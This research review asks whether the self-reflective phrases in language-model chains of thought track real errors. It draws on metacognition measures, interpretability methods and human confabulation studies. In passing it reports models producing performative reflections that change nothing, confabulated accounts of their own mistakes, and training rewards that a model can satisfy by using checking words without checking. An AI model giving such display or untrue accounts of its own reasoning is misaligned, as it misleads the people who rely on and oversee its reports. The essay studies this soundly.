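# Whether trained self-reflection in language models tracks real errors or imitates the look of checking

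## What it means for a reflection to track an error

Many recent large language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they give a final answer. The models often interrupt this reasoning with phrases like "wait, that is wrong" in the middle of a calculation or "this could cause harm" in the middle of an answer to a request. A reflection is a passage in which a model reconsiders, checks or revises what it has already written, and a safety reflection is one that concerns harm. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, a study of where the word "wait" comes from, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out that some monitoring tools and some methods for estimating a model's uncertainty treat such words as evidence of reasoning or doubt. It is unsettled whether the words are reliable evidence. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed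 answer on how far models can monitor and regulate their own processing, and complained that papers often use "metacognition" for any reflection followed by a revision.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Someone asks a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 50 are divisible by 3 or by 5, and the model writes:

> There are 16 multiples of 3 and 10 multiples of 5, so the answer is 26. Wait, that is wrong. I counted 15, 30 and 45 twice. The answer is 23.

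The answer is right, and the passage reads like a person catching a slip. But double counting is the usual mistake in this kind of problem, and a model may have learned from worked solutions that a correction tends to follow such a sum. It could then write the same correction even if nothing in its internal state indicated that 26 was wrong.

A useful companion question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 50 are divisible by 7 or by 11. There are 7 multiples of 7 and 4 of 11, and no number in the range is a multiple of both, so the simple sum, 11, is correct. If the model writes "wait, that is wrong" about as often after the correct 11 as after the incorrect 26, the phrase depends on the form of the problem rather than on whether the answer is wrong. One pair of questions would prove little, since the model may have memorised the famous version, but a few hundred pairs would be informative.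 Reflections track errors if they occur more often, and change the outcome more, when there is a real error or risk than when there is none. Imitative reflections follow learned textual patterns and occur in both cases.

### How models come to reflect

Pretraining, the longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict very large amounts of text, some of it by people who correct themselves as they write. Pretrained models already show traces of this habit. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports unprompted self-reflection in about 0.6% of a pretrained model's answers to MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found "wait" and "Aha" in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

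Developers then usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. When those examples are long chains of thought, often written by another reasoning model, the model learns their style as well as their mathematics.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a batch of answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the text of the higher-scoring answers more probable. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a simple version. The developers trained a model called R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, rewarding correct final answers and the required format, but not checking. Partway through training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in the model's reflections, which the developers called an "aha moment". For the released model, R1, they began with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning.

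A reward on final answers favours a reflection that corrects a wrong answer, but it does not penalise a useless reflection in a response that reaches the right answer anyway, so both kinds can survive training. Some developers reward the wording itself. *REA-RL* (2025) describes a reward that penalises a response when its density of "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but" falls in the lowest fifth of the training data. This was meant to stop a separate reward for brevity from eliminating reflection, but a model can satisfy it by using those words without checking anything.

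Evidence from open models suggests that they learn to write "wait" from training data. Kou and colleagues examined 18 runs in which reinforcement learning started from a pretrained model that did not write "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points across the runs, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of them. Of 14 such models that developers instead fine-tuned on reasoning traces, 13 began using it. This finding is about vocabulary, and a model that learned the word from training data could still use it when it has spotted an error, as people do after learning the word from others.

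### Four claims that people run together

To say that the model in the example "noticed its mistake" is to make at least four claims:

1. The model holds information about its error: after it writes 26, its internal state differs in some systematic way from its state after a correct sum.
2. That information sets off the reflection.
3. The reflection changes the outcome.
4. The model's description of what went wrong is true.

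Each of these can be true without the others, and much of the literature doesn't distinguish them. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) compares a newly trained model with a baseline on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The new model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the baseline, and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29. The paper concludes that the new model can actively monitor its reasoning and recover from errors. *SRPO* (2025) similarly concludes that its model develops a "self-verification" ability, because reflection, correction and backtracking became more frequent during training. The words it counts as signs of these behaviors include "but" and "maybe". Neither paper's count separates reflections on wrong steps from reflections on right ones, so both counts would also rise if the model merely expressed doubt more often.

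Psychologists distinguish monitoring (registering how well one is doing) from control (adjusting what one does). *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) applies that distinction to twenty models, all at or near the frontier in early 2026. Each model answered questions and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. The measure is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right ones. The difference averaged 39 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash kept at least 95% of its answers whether they were right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers on every task while scoring 100% on four of the five. Cacioli reads the Gemini pattern as consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with no monitoring at all, and one cannot tell which is true from keep-or-withdraw choices.

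A model's answer can also change without the model detecting an error. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI gave partly trained versions of OLMo-2, an open model, chains of thought that led to wrong answers, and added "Wait," at the end. The model recovered from a planted error at least once in 231 of 240 combinations of model version and dataset, and from its own earlier errors in 154 of 240. Recovering at least once is a low bar, though the success rate also rose with more pretraining. The result shows that models can use a second attempt, but not that they know when to make one, because the experimenters supplied the "Wait,". The paper also counts every correct answer given after misleading reasoning as reflection, calling it "implicit" if the text never mentions a mistake. That would include a model that ignored the bad reasoning and solved the problem afresh.

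Conversely, a model sometimes announces a problem and then carries on as before. *FoE* (2026), a study of how errors multiply in reasoning models, found that reflection removed very little of the accumulated error in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. In some cases the model changed the wording but kept reasoning from the same faulty step. A reflection is performative if it reads as deliberation but does not measurably change the outcome.

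The remaining question is whether the explanation is true. In the invented transcript this is easy to check, because 15, 30 and 45 really are the double-counted numbers. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) describes a systematic check, in which researchers planted one error in a chain of arithmetic or an equation, asked a small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to name the earliest wrong step, and measured how far its answer was from the actual error. A fair share of its answers named the exact step, and a small number named a later one. The researchers asked for these diagnoses, so the result does not cover explanations that a model volunteers. Even a correct diagnosis may not be why the model wrote "wait". A model could write the word out of habit, redo the sum, find the double count and report it accurately. A false explanation given with apparent sincerity is called a confabulation,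 and people produce them too.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Many studies of self-knowledge in models ask for a confidence rating or read one off the model's token probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right: of the answers to which a model gives 80%, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses as its main measure. The researcher sorts N answers into M bins by stated confidence. In the notation of the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), slightly rearranged:

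ECE = Σₘ (|bₘ| / N) × |acc(bₘ) − conf(bₘ)|

Here |bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(bₘ) is the share of them that are right, and conf(bₘ) is their average stated confidence. A value of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

A model that is right 70% of the time and states "70%" after every answer has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, because all its answers fall into one bin where accuracy and confidence are both 0.70. Yet its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers, since it is the same for right and wrong ones. The model has no metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well judgments about one's own answers separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

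A common measure of sensitivity is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model that always states 70% has an AUROC of 0.5 because every comparison is a tie.

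Confidence scores can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly while being badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a hypothetical participant who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. If 70% of the answers are right, the AUROC is 1, but the ECE is about 0.30, which is very poor. A user who learned that 99% meant a wrong answer could still sort the answers perfectly.

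Measured values lie in between. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia questions, using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the confidence score. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. The most accurate model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, had the lowest AUROC, and the least accurate, Llama-3-8B-Base, had the highest. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows that a more accurate model's confidence scores are not necessarily better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

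### Reflections as alarms

A reflection is usually all or nothing: the model writes "wait" or it does not. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, handles this case well. Treat the reflection as an alarm. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers on which the alarm sounds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers on which it sounds. Then

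d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.2) about −0.84. A d' of zero means that the alarm does not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The companion measure, the criterion, captures how readily the alarm sounds at all:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A lower criterion means a readier alarm. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and each get 70 right.

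| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reflections on the 70 right answers | 28 | 14 |
| Reflections on the 30 wrong answers | 12 | 21 |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 20% |
| Hit rate | 40% | 70% |
| d' | 0 | about 1.37 |
| Criterion c | about 0.25 | about 0.16 |

Model A reflects 40 times, and 12 of those reflections (30%) fall on errors. Errors also make up 30% of all its answers, so A reflects on right and wrong answers at the same rate. Model B reflects 35 times, and 21 of those reflections (60%) fall on errors. A count of reflective phrases would miss this difference and put A slightly ahead.

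That last percentage depends on how often the model errs. If B kept its false-alarm rate of 20% and hit rate of 70% but answered 95 of 100 questions correctly, it would produce about 19 false alarms and 3 or 4 hits. Most of its reflections would then confirm an answer that was already right, and a casual reader might call them empty, although d' would be unchanged. Finding that most reflections change nothing is therefore weaker evidence of imitation than it sounds, at least for a strong model on easy questions.

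Kou and colleagues ran a version of this test on OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published its intermediate training stages. They wrote the opening steps of a solution, made a copy with one arithmetic error, let the model continue both, and checked whether a revision word appeared within two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 47.1% of the flawed openings and 19.9% of the clean ones. Afterwards, it followed 73.7% and 25.4%. The model became better at telling flawed steps from clean ones, with d' rising from 0.77 to 1.29, but it also became more likely to write "wait" when there was no error, and the criterion fell from 0.46 to 0.01. A d' of 1.29 is far from pure imitation, though the test covers only planted arithmetic errors.

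The formula for d' assumes that the internal evidence in the two kinds of case follows two bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a guide for experiments on people, consider this assumption tolerable when the task is to detect something in the outside world, but highly problematic when the two kinds of case are a subject's own right and wrong answers. The alarm in models A and B concerns their own answers, so d' can shift with their general readiness to express confidence, which it should not measure. The 1.37 for model B is therefore only a convenient summary.

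Skill at the task also affects measures of self-insight. Someone who guesses on every trial of a two-choice task is right only by luck, so even perfect self-insight could not identify the right answers. Psychologists account for this with meta-d', the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d' by the task d' gives a measure of efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the evidence behind the answers, and 0.7 means that they use 70% of it. Servajean and Servajean obtained ratios from about 0.65 to about 0.90 for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on two-choice tasks such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. In one comparison across tasks, AUROC and the meta-d' ratio ranked two models in opposite orders.

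The meta-d' method needs a two-choice task, and most mathematics problems don't have that form. Cacioli applied it to open-ended questions in an earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but abandoned that use because the ratio comes out near 1 by construction on such questions. Servajean and Servajean allow open answers to be relabeled as right or wrong, though this risks breaking the method's assumptions. Planted errors with matched clean controls seem safer for testing reflections in free-form reasoning.

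### Looking inside the model

All of these measures are based on a model's output. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates evidence about behaviour from evidence about representations (what information the model encodes) and about mechanisms (how it computes and uses that information). Researchers can study representations and mechanisms in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

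At each layer, a language model represents each token, in the context of the text before it, as a vector of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from those vectors. To test for an error signal, they would collect hidden states just after many right and wrong intermediate answers, train the probe on some of them, and see whether it can label the rest. Success would support the claim that the model holds information about its error, but it would not show that the model uses that information. The probe might also have learned to detect something correlated with error, such as the difficulty of the question. *From Emergence to Control* reports that hidden states in pretrained models distinguish reflective contexts from non-reflective ones, but this does not show that they distinguish wrong steps from right ones.

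Activation patching tests whether a hidden state causes a behavior. The researcher runs the model on two matched texts, copies a hidden state from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Suppose the model gives "wait" a probability of 0.60 after a wrong sum and 0.10 after a right one, and copying one layer's hidden state from the first run into the second raises the second probability to 0.45. The patch has closed 0.35 of the 0.50 gap, an effect of 0.7. An effect near 1 would mean that the copied state is enough on its own to produce the difference. If the two texts differ in little besides the error, the result is evidence about whether information about the error triggers the reflection.

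A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states as it writes to make some behaviour more or less likely. They often compute it as the average difference between the hidden states for two sets of texts, such as texts with and without reflection. If adding the vector makes the model write "wait" more often after right and wrong steps alike, the researchers have found a way to control how often it writes the word. A direction that increases corrections of wrong steps but not of right ones would be better evidence of an error signal.

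### Three answers

There are three broad views on whether reflections track errors and risks. The first is that reflection is mostly imitation: models write "wait" where their training text would have had it, so the word is weak evidence about whether the previous step was wrong. The second is that reflection expresses a real internal evaluation, in which the model's hidden states register a likely error and make both reflection and correction more probable. The third is that models do have an internal error signal, often a good one, but it seldom determines what they write or whether they change their answer.

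All three views are compatible with the vocabulary of reflection coming from training data, and both the imitation view and the unused-signal view predict many reflections that achieve nothing. Those two views differ on whether a probe can find the error in the hidden states when the text shows no sign of it. The unused-signal and real-evaluation views differ on whether changing that internal signal changes the reflection, and whether the reflection then repairs more wrong answers than the same amount of extra text without reflection. Planted errors help test all three views, since pure imitation predicts a d' near zero. The answer may also differ between models, and even between two stages of training of the same model, as it did for OLMo-3. Safety reflections are harder to score than arithmetic because they have no answer key, so someone has to decide how much risk a request really carries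 before anyone can count a hit or a false alarm.

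## How people detect their own errors and misreport their own minds

Many of the terms used to study reflection in language models, including monitoring, metacognitive sensitivity and confabulation, come from experiments on people. Some of those experiments show that people catch their own slips within a fraction of a second, while others show that they give fluent but false explanations of what they have just done.

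### Catching a slip

Rabbitt (1966) timed people as they repeatedly chose among 4 or 10 responses. People who made a mistake often corrected it without anyone pointing it out, and the correcting response came 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than an equivalent correct response. If they had started the choice over, they should have been no faster than usual. More likely, the brain was still processing the stimulus when the wrong response went out, and it reached the right answer just afterward.

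Electrodes on the scalp later picked up two signals that follow such slips. The error-related negativity, or ERN, is a dip in voltage over the front and centre of the head that peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after a wrong response. The error positivity, or Pe, is a slower positive wave further back that occurs roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the error.

Awareness of an error is associated with a brain signal called the error positivity (Pe). According to the review *Error awareness and the insula*, researchers long believed that another signal, the error-related negativity (ERN), followed every error, while the Pe followed only errors that people noticed. Some later experiments found a smaller ERN on errors that people were less likely to notice, though *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* lists a number of others that found no such link. In *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*,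 Steinhauser and Yeung (2012) treat awareness as a separate decision, made when evidence of an error builds up past a criterion. In their account, the size of the Pe reflects how much evidence has built up, and a person can have some evidence of an error but not report one because the evidence fell short of the criterion.

In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) separated the two signals using a letter task. Participants had to identify the middle letter in a row and ignore the letters on either side, which were all the same and always called for a different key. On a third of the trials the middle letter never appeared, so participants couldn't know the right answer but did know that the key for the side letters was wrong. After each response they marked it as correct, an error or unsure.

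The main analysis covers only the 21 of 33 participants who were good at this. They flagged 81.6% of these detectable errors and 2.9% of their other guesses. The flagged errors produced a clear Pe and no measurable ERN, which makes sense if the ERN depends on comparing a response with the right answer. The absence of the ERN is less certain than the presence of the Pe, because a small negative difference appeared when the researchers used a different set of correct trials as the baseline. They attribute that difference to the baseline trials.

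When the middle letter was visible, the same 21 people flagged 85% of their errors and only about 0.5% of their correct responses. OLMo-3 was far less selective in writing "wait", even after reinforcement learning. The two results can't be compared fairly, because the model was tested on planted arithmetic errors and the people on their own slips of the finger, but the human figures show how selective error detection can be.

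These studies all fail to distinguish errors people didn't notice from errors they noticed but didn't report. Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013) point out in *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?* that researchers sort errors into noticed and unnoticed by asking people to signal them.

### Why doubt is not yet detection

Being unsure of an answer differs from judging it wrong. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, make the difference precise with a task in which a person says whether something is moving left or right. The true direction, d, is −1 for left and +1 for right. The person's brain receives a noisy sample, X, from a bell curve centred on d with standard deviation σ, and the person answers "right" if X is above zero and "left" otherwise. Confidence is the probability that this answer is correct, given the evidence in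 the person's brain.

In a first-order model, the same sample drives both the choice and the confidence. If left and right are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X|/σ²))

Since |X| is never negative, confidence never falls below 0.5. Suppose the true direction is left, σ is 1, and the sample is +0.05. The person wrongly answers "right" with a confidence of about 0.52. That is nearly a guess, but the person can't conclude that "left" was the better answer, because any sample favouring left would have produced the answer "left".

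A first-order system can still have good metacognitive sensitivity. Its errors tend to come from samples near zero, so its confidence is lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Fleming and Daw show that it also reproduces a well-known pattern in human data, in which stronger stimuli raise confidence in right answers and lower it in wrong ones. A system that has lower confidence in its wrong answers but never detects an error can therefore have an AUROC well above 0.5, like those Cacioli measured in open models.

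Confidence can drop below 0.5 only if the system has evidence that was not used to make the choice. The simplest source is evidence that arrives after the answer, as in what Fleming and Daw call the postdecisional model. If the person who answered "right" on a sample of +0.05 then receives an independent sample of −0.80, the total is −0.75. Confidence in "right" falls to about 0.18, so the person now thinks the answer was probably a mistake.

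In the second-order model, which researchers have since tried on language models, the signal used to evaluate a decision is partly separate from the start from the signal used to make it. The evaluator uses its own noisy sample and the answer given, but has no direct access to the sample behind that answer. It estimates how likely the decision was to be right, much as a person would judge somebody else's answer.

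If both samples have a σ of 1 and their noise is independent, the decision is correct 84% of the time, so a "rightward" answer alone favours rightward motion by about 5 to 1. An evaluating sample of −0.80 favours leftward motion by about 5 to 1. The two nearly cancel, leaving confidence in the answer at about 0.52, so the answer stands. A sample of −1.5 favours leftward motion by 20 to 1, which lowers confidence to about 0.21 and reverses the answer.

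The more noise the two samples share, the less information the evaluator can add. If they are equally noisy and perfectly correlated, the second-order model reduces to the first-order one and errors become undetectable again. Error detection therefore rules out the plain first-order model, but it doesn't require the second-order one, because evidence that arrives after the decision can also reveal an error. A language model that wrote 26, redid the sum and got 23 would be using such later evidence, so its correction would not show that a separate signal had been checking the first answer.

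There are still two reasons to favor the second-order model for people. Some error detection is very fast, which suits a parallel signal better than one that keeps accumulating. The model also predicts, oddly, that people judge their answers more accurately after giving them than before, because the answer itself is information about a process they can't see directly. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports this improvement in two experiments. The model also predicts lower overall confidence after a response, but this appeared only in the second experiment.

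### Reasons for choices

People are much less reliable when asked why they did something. Stark examples come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to one such patient's left hemisphere, which controlled speech, and a snowy scene to the right. Asked to pick related pictures, the patient chose a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The shovel matched the snow, which the speaking hemisphere had not seen, but the patient explained without hesitation that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga hypothesised, according to NEJM Clinician's summary, that an "interpreter" in the left frontal cortex tries to make sense of things, even for the wrong reasons.

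Few people have had this operation, so it would be rash to generalise from them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that healthy people do something similar. In their best-known demonstration, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it. In another study, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" became more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They explained their answer by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

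Nisbett and Wilson's explanation was that people pick a plausible cause for a choice rather than look inward for it. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows compared people's accounts of what had influenced their judgments of a person with the guesses of observers who had only a brief description of the situation. Across four judgments, the correlations between the two sets of answers ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. When the subjects were right, as they were about what had shaped their judgments of intelligence, the observers were right too. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than such an observer's guess.

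That standard is hard to meet in the invented sum with 15, 30 and 45. The model's explanation of its mistake is true, but anyone who knew the problem could have guessed it from the answer 26.

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence has gaps. They concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that other factors may have mattered more to a given shopper's choice. A critic's reanalysis of the observer experiment found signs that subjects did have access to their own mental processes. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) recount in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that the wider debate stalled partly because nobody could say what a genuine introspective report should look like for comparison.

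### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

Participants spotted 46 of 354 swaps (13%) immediately. Including those they mentioned only in an interview afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. Making the two faces less alike did not improve detection. Some explanations praised features that only the wrong face had. A few instead described the face originally chosen, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who was not smiling in the swapped photo.

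Raters who did not know which explanations followed a face swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ordinary ones. The only clear difference was that people questioned their own motives slightly more often after a swap, though still in only 5% of explanations. The 2006 study used word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning to compare 228 ordinary explanations with 163 for swapped faces from a new group of participants, and found very few differences. If the same holds for language models, close reading will not reveal which reflections respond to an error.

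People can also mistake an outcome they intended for an error. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) led participants to reject the outcome they had wanted, with very high confidence, because they had reached it through a wrong movement.

### What people do know about themselves

The most direct challenge to choice blindness is that participants may notice the swap without saying so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews had ruled out a fear of speaking up. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this on a computer by measuring participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and later asking them to pick out the swapped pairs from memory.

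When the task used colour photographs, participants failed to report 138 swaps during the task but correctly identified 115 of them afterwards. Their pupils also widened on unreported swaps. Some had assumed they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten participants who reported no swaps during the task, nine thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them anyway. These eight were not quite confabulating, because they knew the picture was not the one they had chosen.

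When the task used faces, as in the original experiment, participants identified only 20 of 68 unreported swaps, and some of those may have been lucky guesses. Pupils widened on unreported swaps here too, even on those that participants later failed to identify. Grassi and colleagues interpret this as conscious noticing, but a wider pupil could also mean that the brain registered a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it. Their results probably explain many of the unreported swaps in computerised versions of the task, but they are a weaker explanation for those in the card trick, which used unfamiliar faces and gave participants no computer to blame.

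Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their current sensations and what they are attending to, and that they know their emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. They doubt that people know the processes that produce these states. A shopper can know that the right-hand stockings seem better without knowing why. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking study have mistaken what introspection is supposed to be about. Nisbett and Wilson also allow that people might report a process more accurately if someone interrupted it as it was happening, whereas their own subjects answered seconds or minutes later. A reflection in the middle of a chain of thought is closer to the interrupted case.

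People can detect an error without reporting it correctly. Their brains and pupils respond to mismatches that they never mention, which suggests that a model that carries on without writing "wait" may still hold information about its error. People can also give a fluent explanation when they have missed a mismatch, as they did when they explained their preference for a face they had turned down. Language models confabulate too, so a convincing account of a mistake is poor evidence that the model noticed one.

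## The case that reflection is mostly imitation

The argument that reflection is mostly imitation starts with training that rewards final answers. This reward does not depend on whether the model had a reason to check, and it does not penalise a check that finds nothing as long as the answer is right. Checks that repair wrong answers earn more reward on average, but only on problems where the model's first answer was wrong and the model can fix it.

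Fine-tuning on another model's chains of thought is even less selective. The student model learns to predict where the teacher wrote "wait", but the training text doesn't include the hidden states that led the teacher to write it. The student can learn to react to errors that are visible in the text, but it also learns to check correct results where the teacher did so. This training is enough to produce a lot of reflection. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo-3 before either had gone through reinforcement learning. The version fine-tuned to reason at length revised an earlier step in 34.5% of its responses and expressed doubt in 33.1%, compared with 1.0% for each in the version fine-tuned to follow ordinary instructions.

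Reinforcement learning may then amplify reasoning patterns that a model already has. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers trained models that already had more than one such pattern. After training, the share of answers that used one pattern closely matched the share of training problems it suited. The paper suggests that this may also explain the rise of backtracking and "aha moments". This only partly supports the imitation view, because the models also learned which pattern to use on which problem. If the same happened with reflection, models would learn to use it where it helps.

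Some researchers doubt that the wording of a chain of thought matters much. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares a chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory, when the exact words hardly matter. Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic thinks it unlikely that reinforcement learning encourages models to describe their reasoning faithfully. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) go furthest in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describing text generation as a random walk through learned word transitions, in which nothing internal separates a true continuation from a false one.

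That last claim is too strong. OLMo-3 wrote "wait" about three times as often after a planted arithmetic error as after a correct step, and a probe that found errors in hidden states would contradict the claim. It is easier to defend the more moderate claim that models react to some errors but most of their reflections are habit.

### Reflective phrases before reinforcement learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, looked for signs of self-reflection in pretrained models. They gave several models 500 mathematics questions, sampled eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures, and searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". They left out "wait" because it need not signal reflection. Qwen2.5 models used the phrases most, and Llama-3.1-8B never did. Many attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's "aha moment" started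 from Qwen2.5, so some may have rediscovered a habit the model already had.

The researchers read one Qwen model's responses and found reflections that confirmed a right answer, corrected a wrong one, turned a right answer into a wrong one, or repeated without making progress. They call the last two kinds superficial. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflective phrases appeared in responses that ended with a wrong answer.

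This is good evidence about where the phrases come from but weak evidence about what they do. If most of the model's responses were wrong, most of the phrases would appear in wrong responses even if the model inserted them at random. Phrases that signaled real errors would also appear mainly in responses that contain errors. Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a number puzzle that requires repeated tries, and concluded that reinforcement learning turns superficial reflection into effective reflection, though it adds more superficial reflection along the way.

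### What happens after the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest count of what reflections achieve. It covers eight reasoning models of 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote 3,427 responses to problems from five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, Olympiad Bench and Math500. Another language model then marked every line of reasoning that gave a candidate answer. Human raters checked a sample of 426 marks and accepted about 94% of them.

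The researchers counted the text between one candidate answer and the next as one reflection, and sorted reflections by whether the answer changed and whether it was right before and after. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning a right answer stayed right or a wrong answer stayed the same. Corrective reflections, which turned a wrong answer into a right one, mostly made up less than 2%. The text after the first candidate answer used 17% to 48% of each model's tokens and added only about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

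Kang and colleagues report that models reflect more on easier problems, which would be odd if reflection responded to errors. Six of the eight models gave more candidate answers per response on Math500, the easiest benchmark, than on AIME 2024. Mistral's Magistral-Small averaged 9.3 on Math500 and 3.9 on AIME. But all eight models wrote more text after their first answer on AIME than on Math500. Qwen3-8B averaged 3,676 tokens after its first answer on AIME and 2,345 on Math500. On easy problems, most models restate their answer more often and reflection fills a larger part of the response, but both the response and the reflection are shorter.

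This count leaves out any reflection before the first candidate answer. A model that wrote "wait" halfway through a calculation, fixed a slip and then gave a right answer would get credit for a good first try and none for reflecting. *FoE* suggests that these earlier reflections matter. Its Qwen 8B reasoning model reflected 62.5% less often in its last solution than in its first. When researchers inserted prompts pointing to early errors, Qwen3-8B made a real correction 67.1% of the time during its first solution and less than 5% of the time in later ones. The reflections that the count includes are therefore probably the least likely to correct an error.

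*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by labelling individual steps throughout the reasoning of four open models. Often a third or more of the steps were reflective, and the share was highest on Math500. Many of these steps rechecked an intermediate result, and 85% to 95% of those rechecks found nothing wrong. When the researchers discouraged the kinds of recheck that had rarely found errors before, token use fell by up to 20.3% with no loss of accuracy.

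The other 5% to 15% of rechecks, which did find errors, are harder to interpret because the study doesn't give the share of intermediate results that were wrong. If 3% were wrong, random rechecks would find an error at most 3% of the time, so a rate of 5% to 15% would mean that the models were fairly good at choosing which results to recheck. The same rate would be poor if 20% were wrong.

### Learning the habit without the skill

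The training experiments in *First Try Matters* are better evidence for imitation than its counts. Kang and colleagues collected chains of thought in which DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B had given the correct answer more than six times. They cut each one after every candidate answer from the first to the sixth, and had the original model write a final answer from each cut. This produced six training sets with different amounts of reflection. Each set held 28 million tokens, so those with more reflection covered fewer problems. The number fell from 6,754 in the set cut at the first answer to 3,405 in the set cut at the sixth.

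The researchers fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. When the chains of thought came from Qwen3-8B, the models trained on the most reflection were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. Reflection after the first answer added only 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of it per response. When the chains of thought came from DeepSeek-R1, better first answers added 2.65 points and later reflection added 1.15.

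Most of the checking in these chains of thought probably followed an answer that was already right, so the models may have had little chance to learn correction. A further experiment addresses much of this concern. For about 6,000 problems, the researchers had one chain of thought with at least one successful correction and another that only confirmed right answers. They varied the share of problems with a correction in the training data from 0% to 100%. This made no consistent difference to how often the models repaired their mistakes. After a wrong candidate answer, the next candidate was right 5.0% to 5.9% of the time for the Llama model and 3.6% to 4.6% for the Qwen model.

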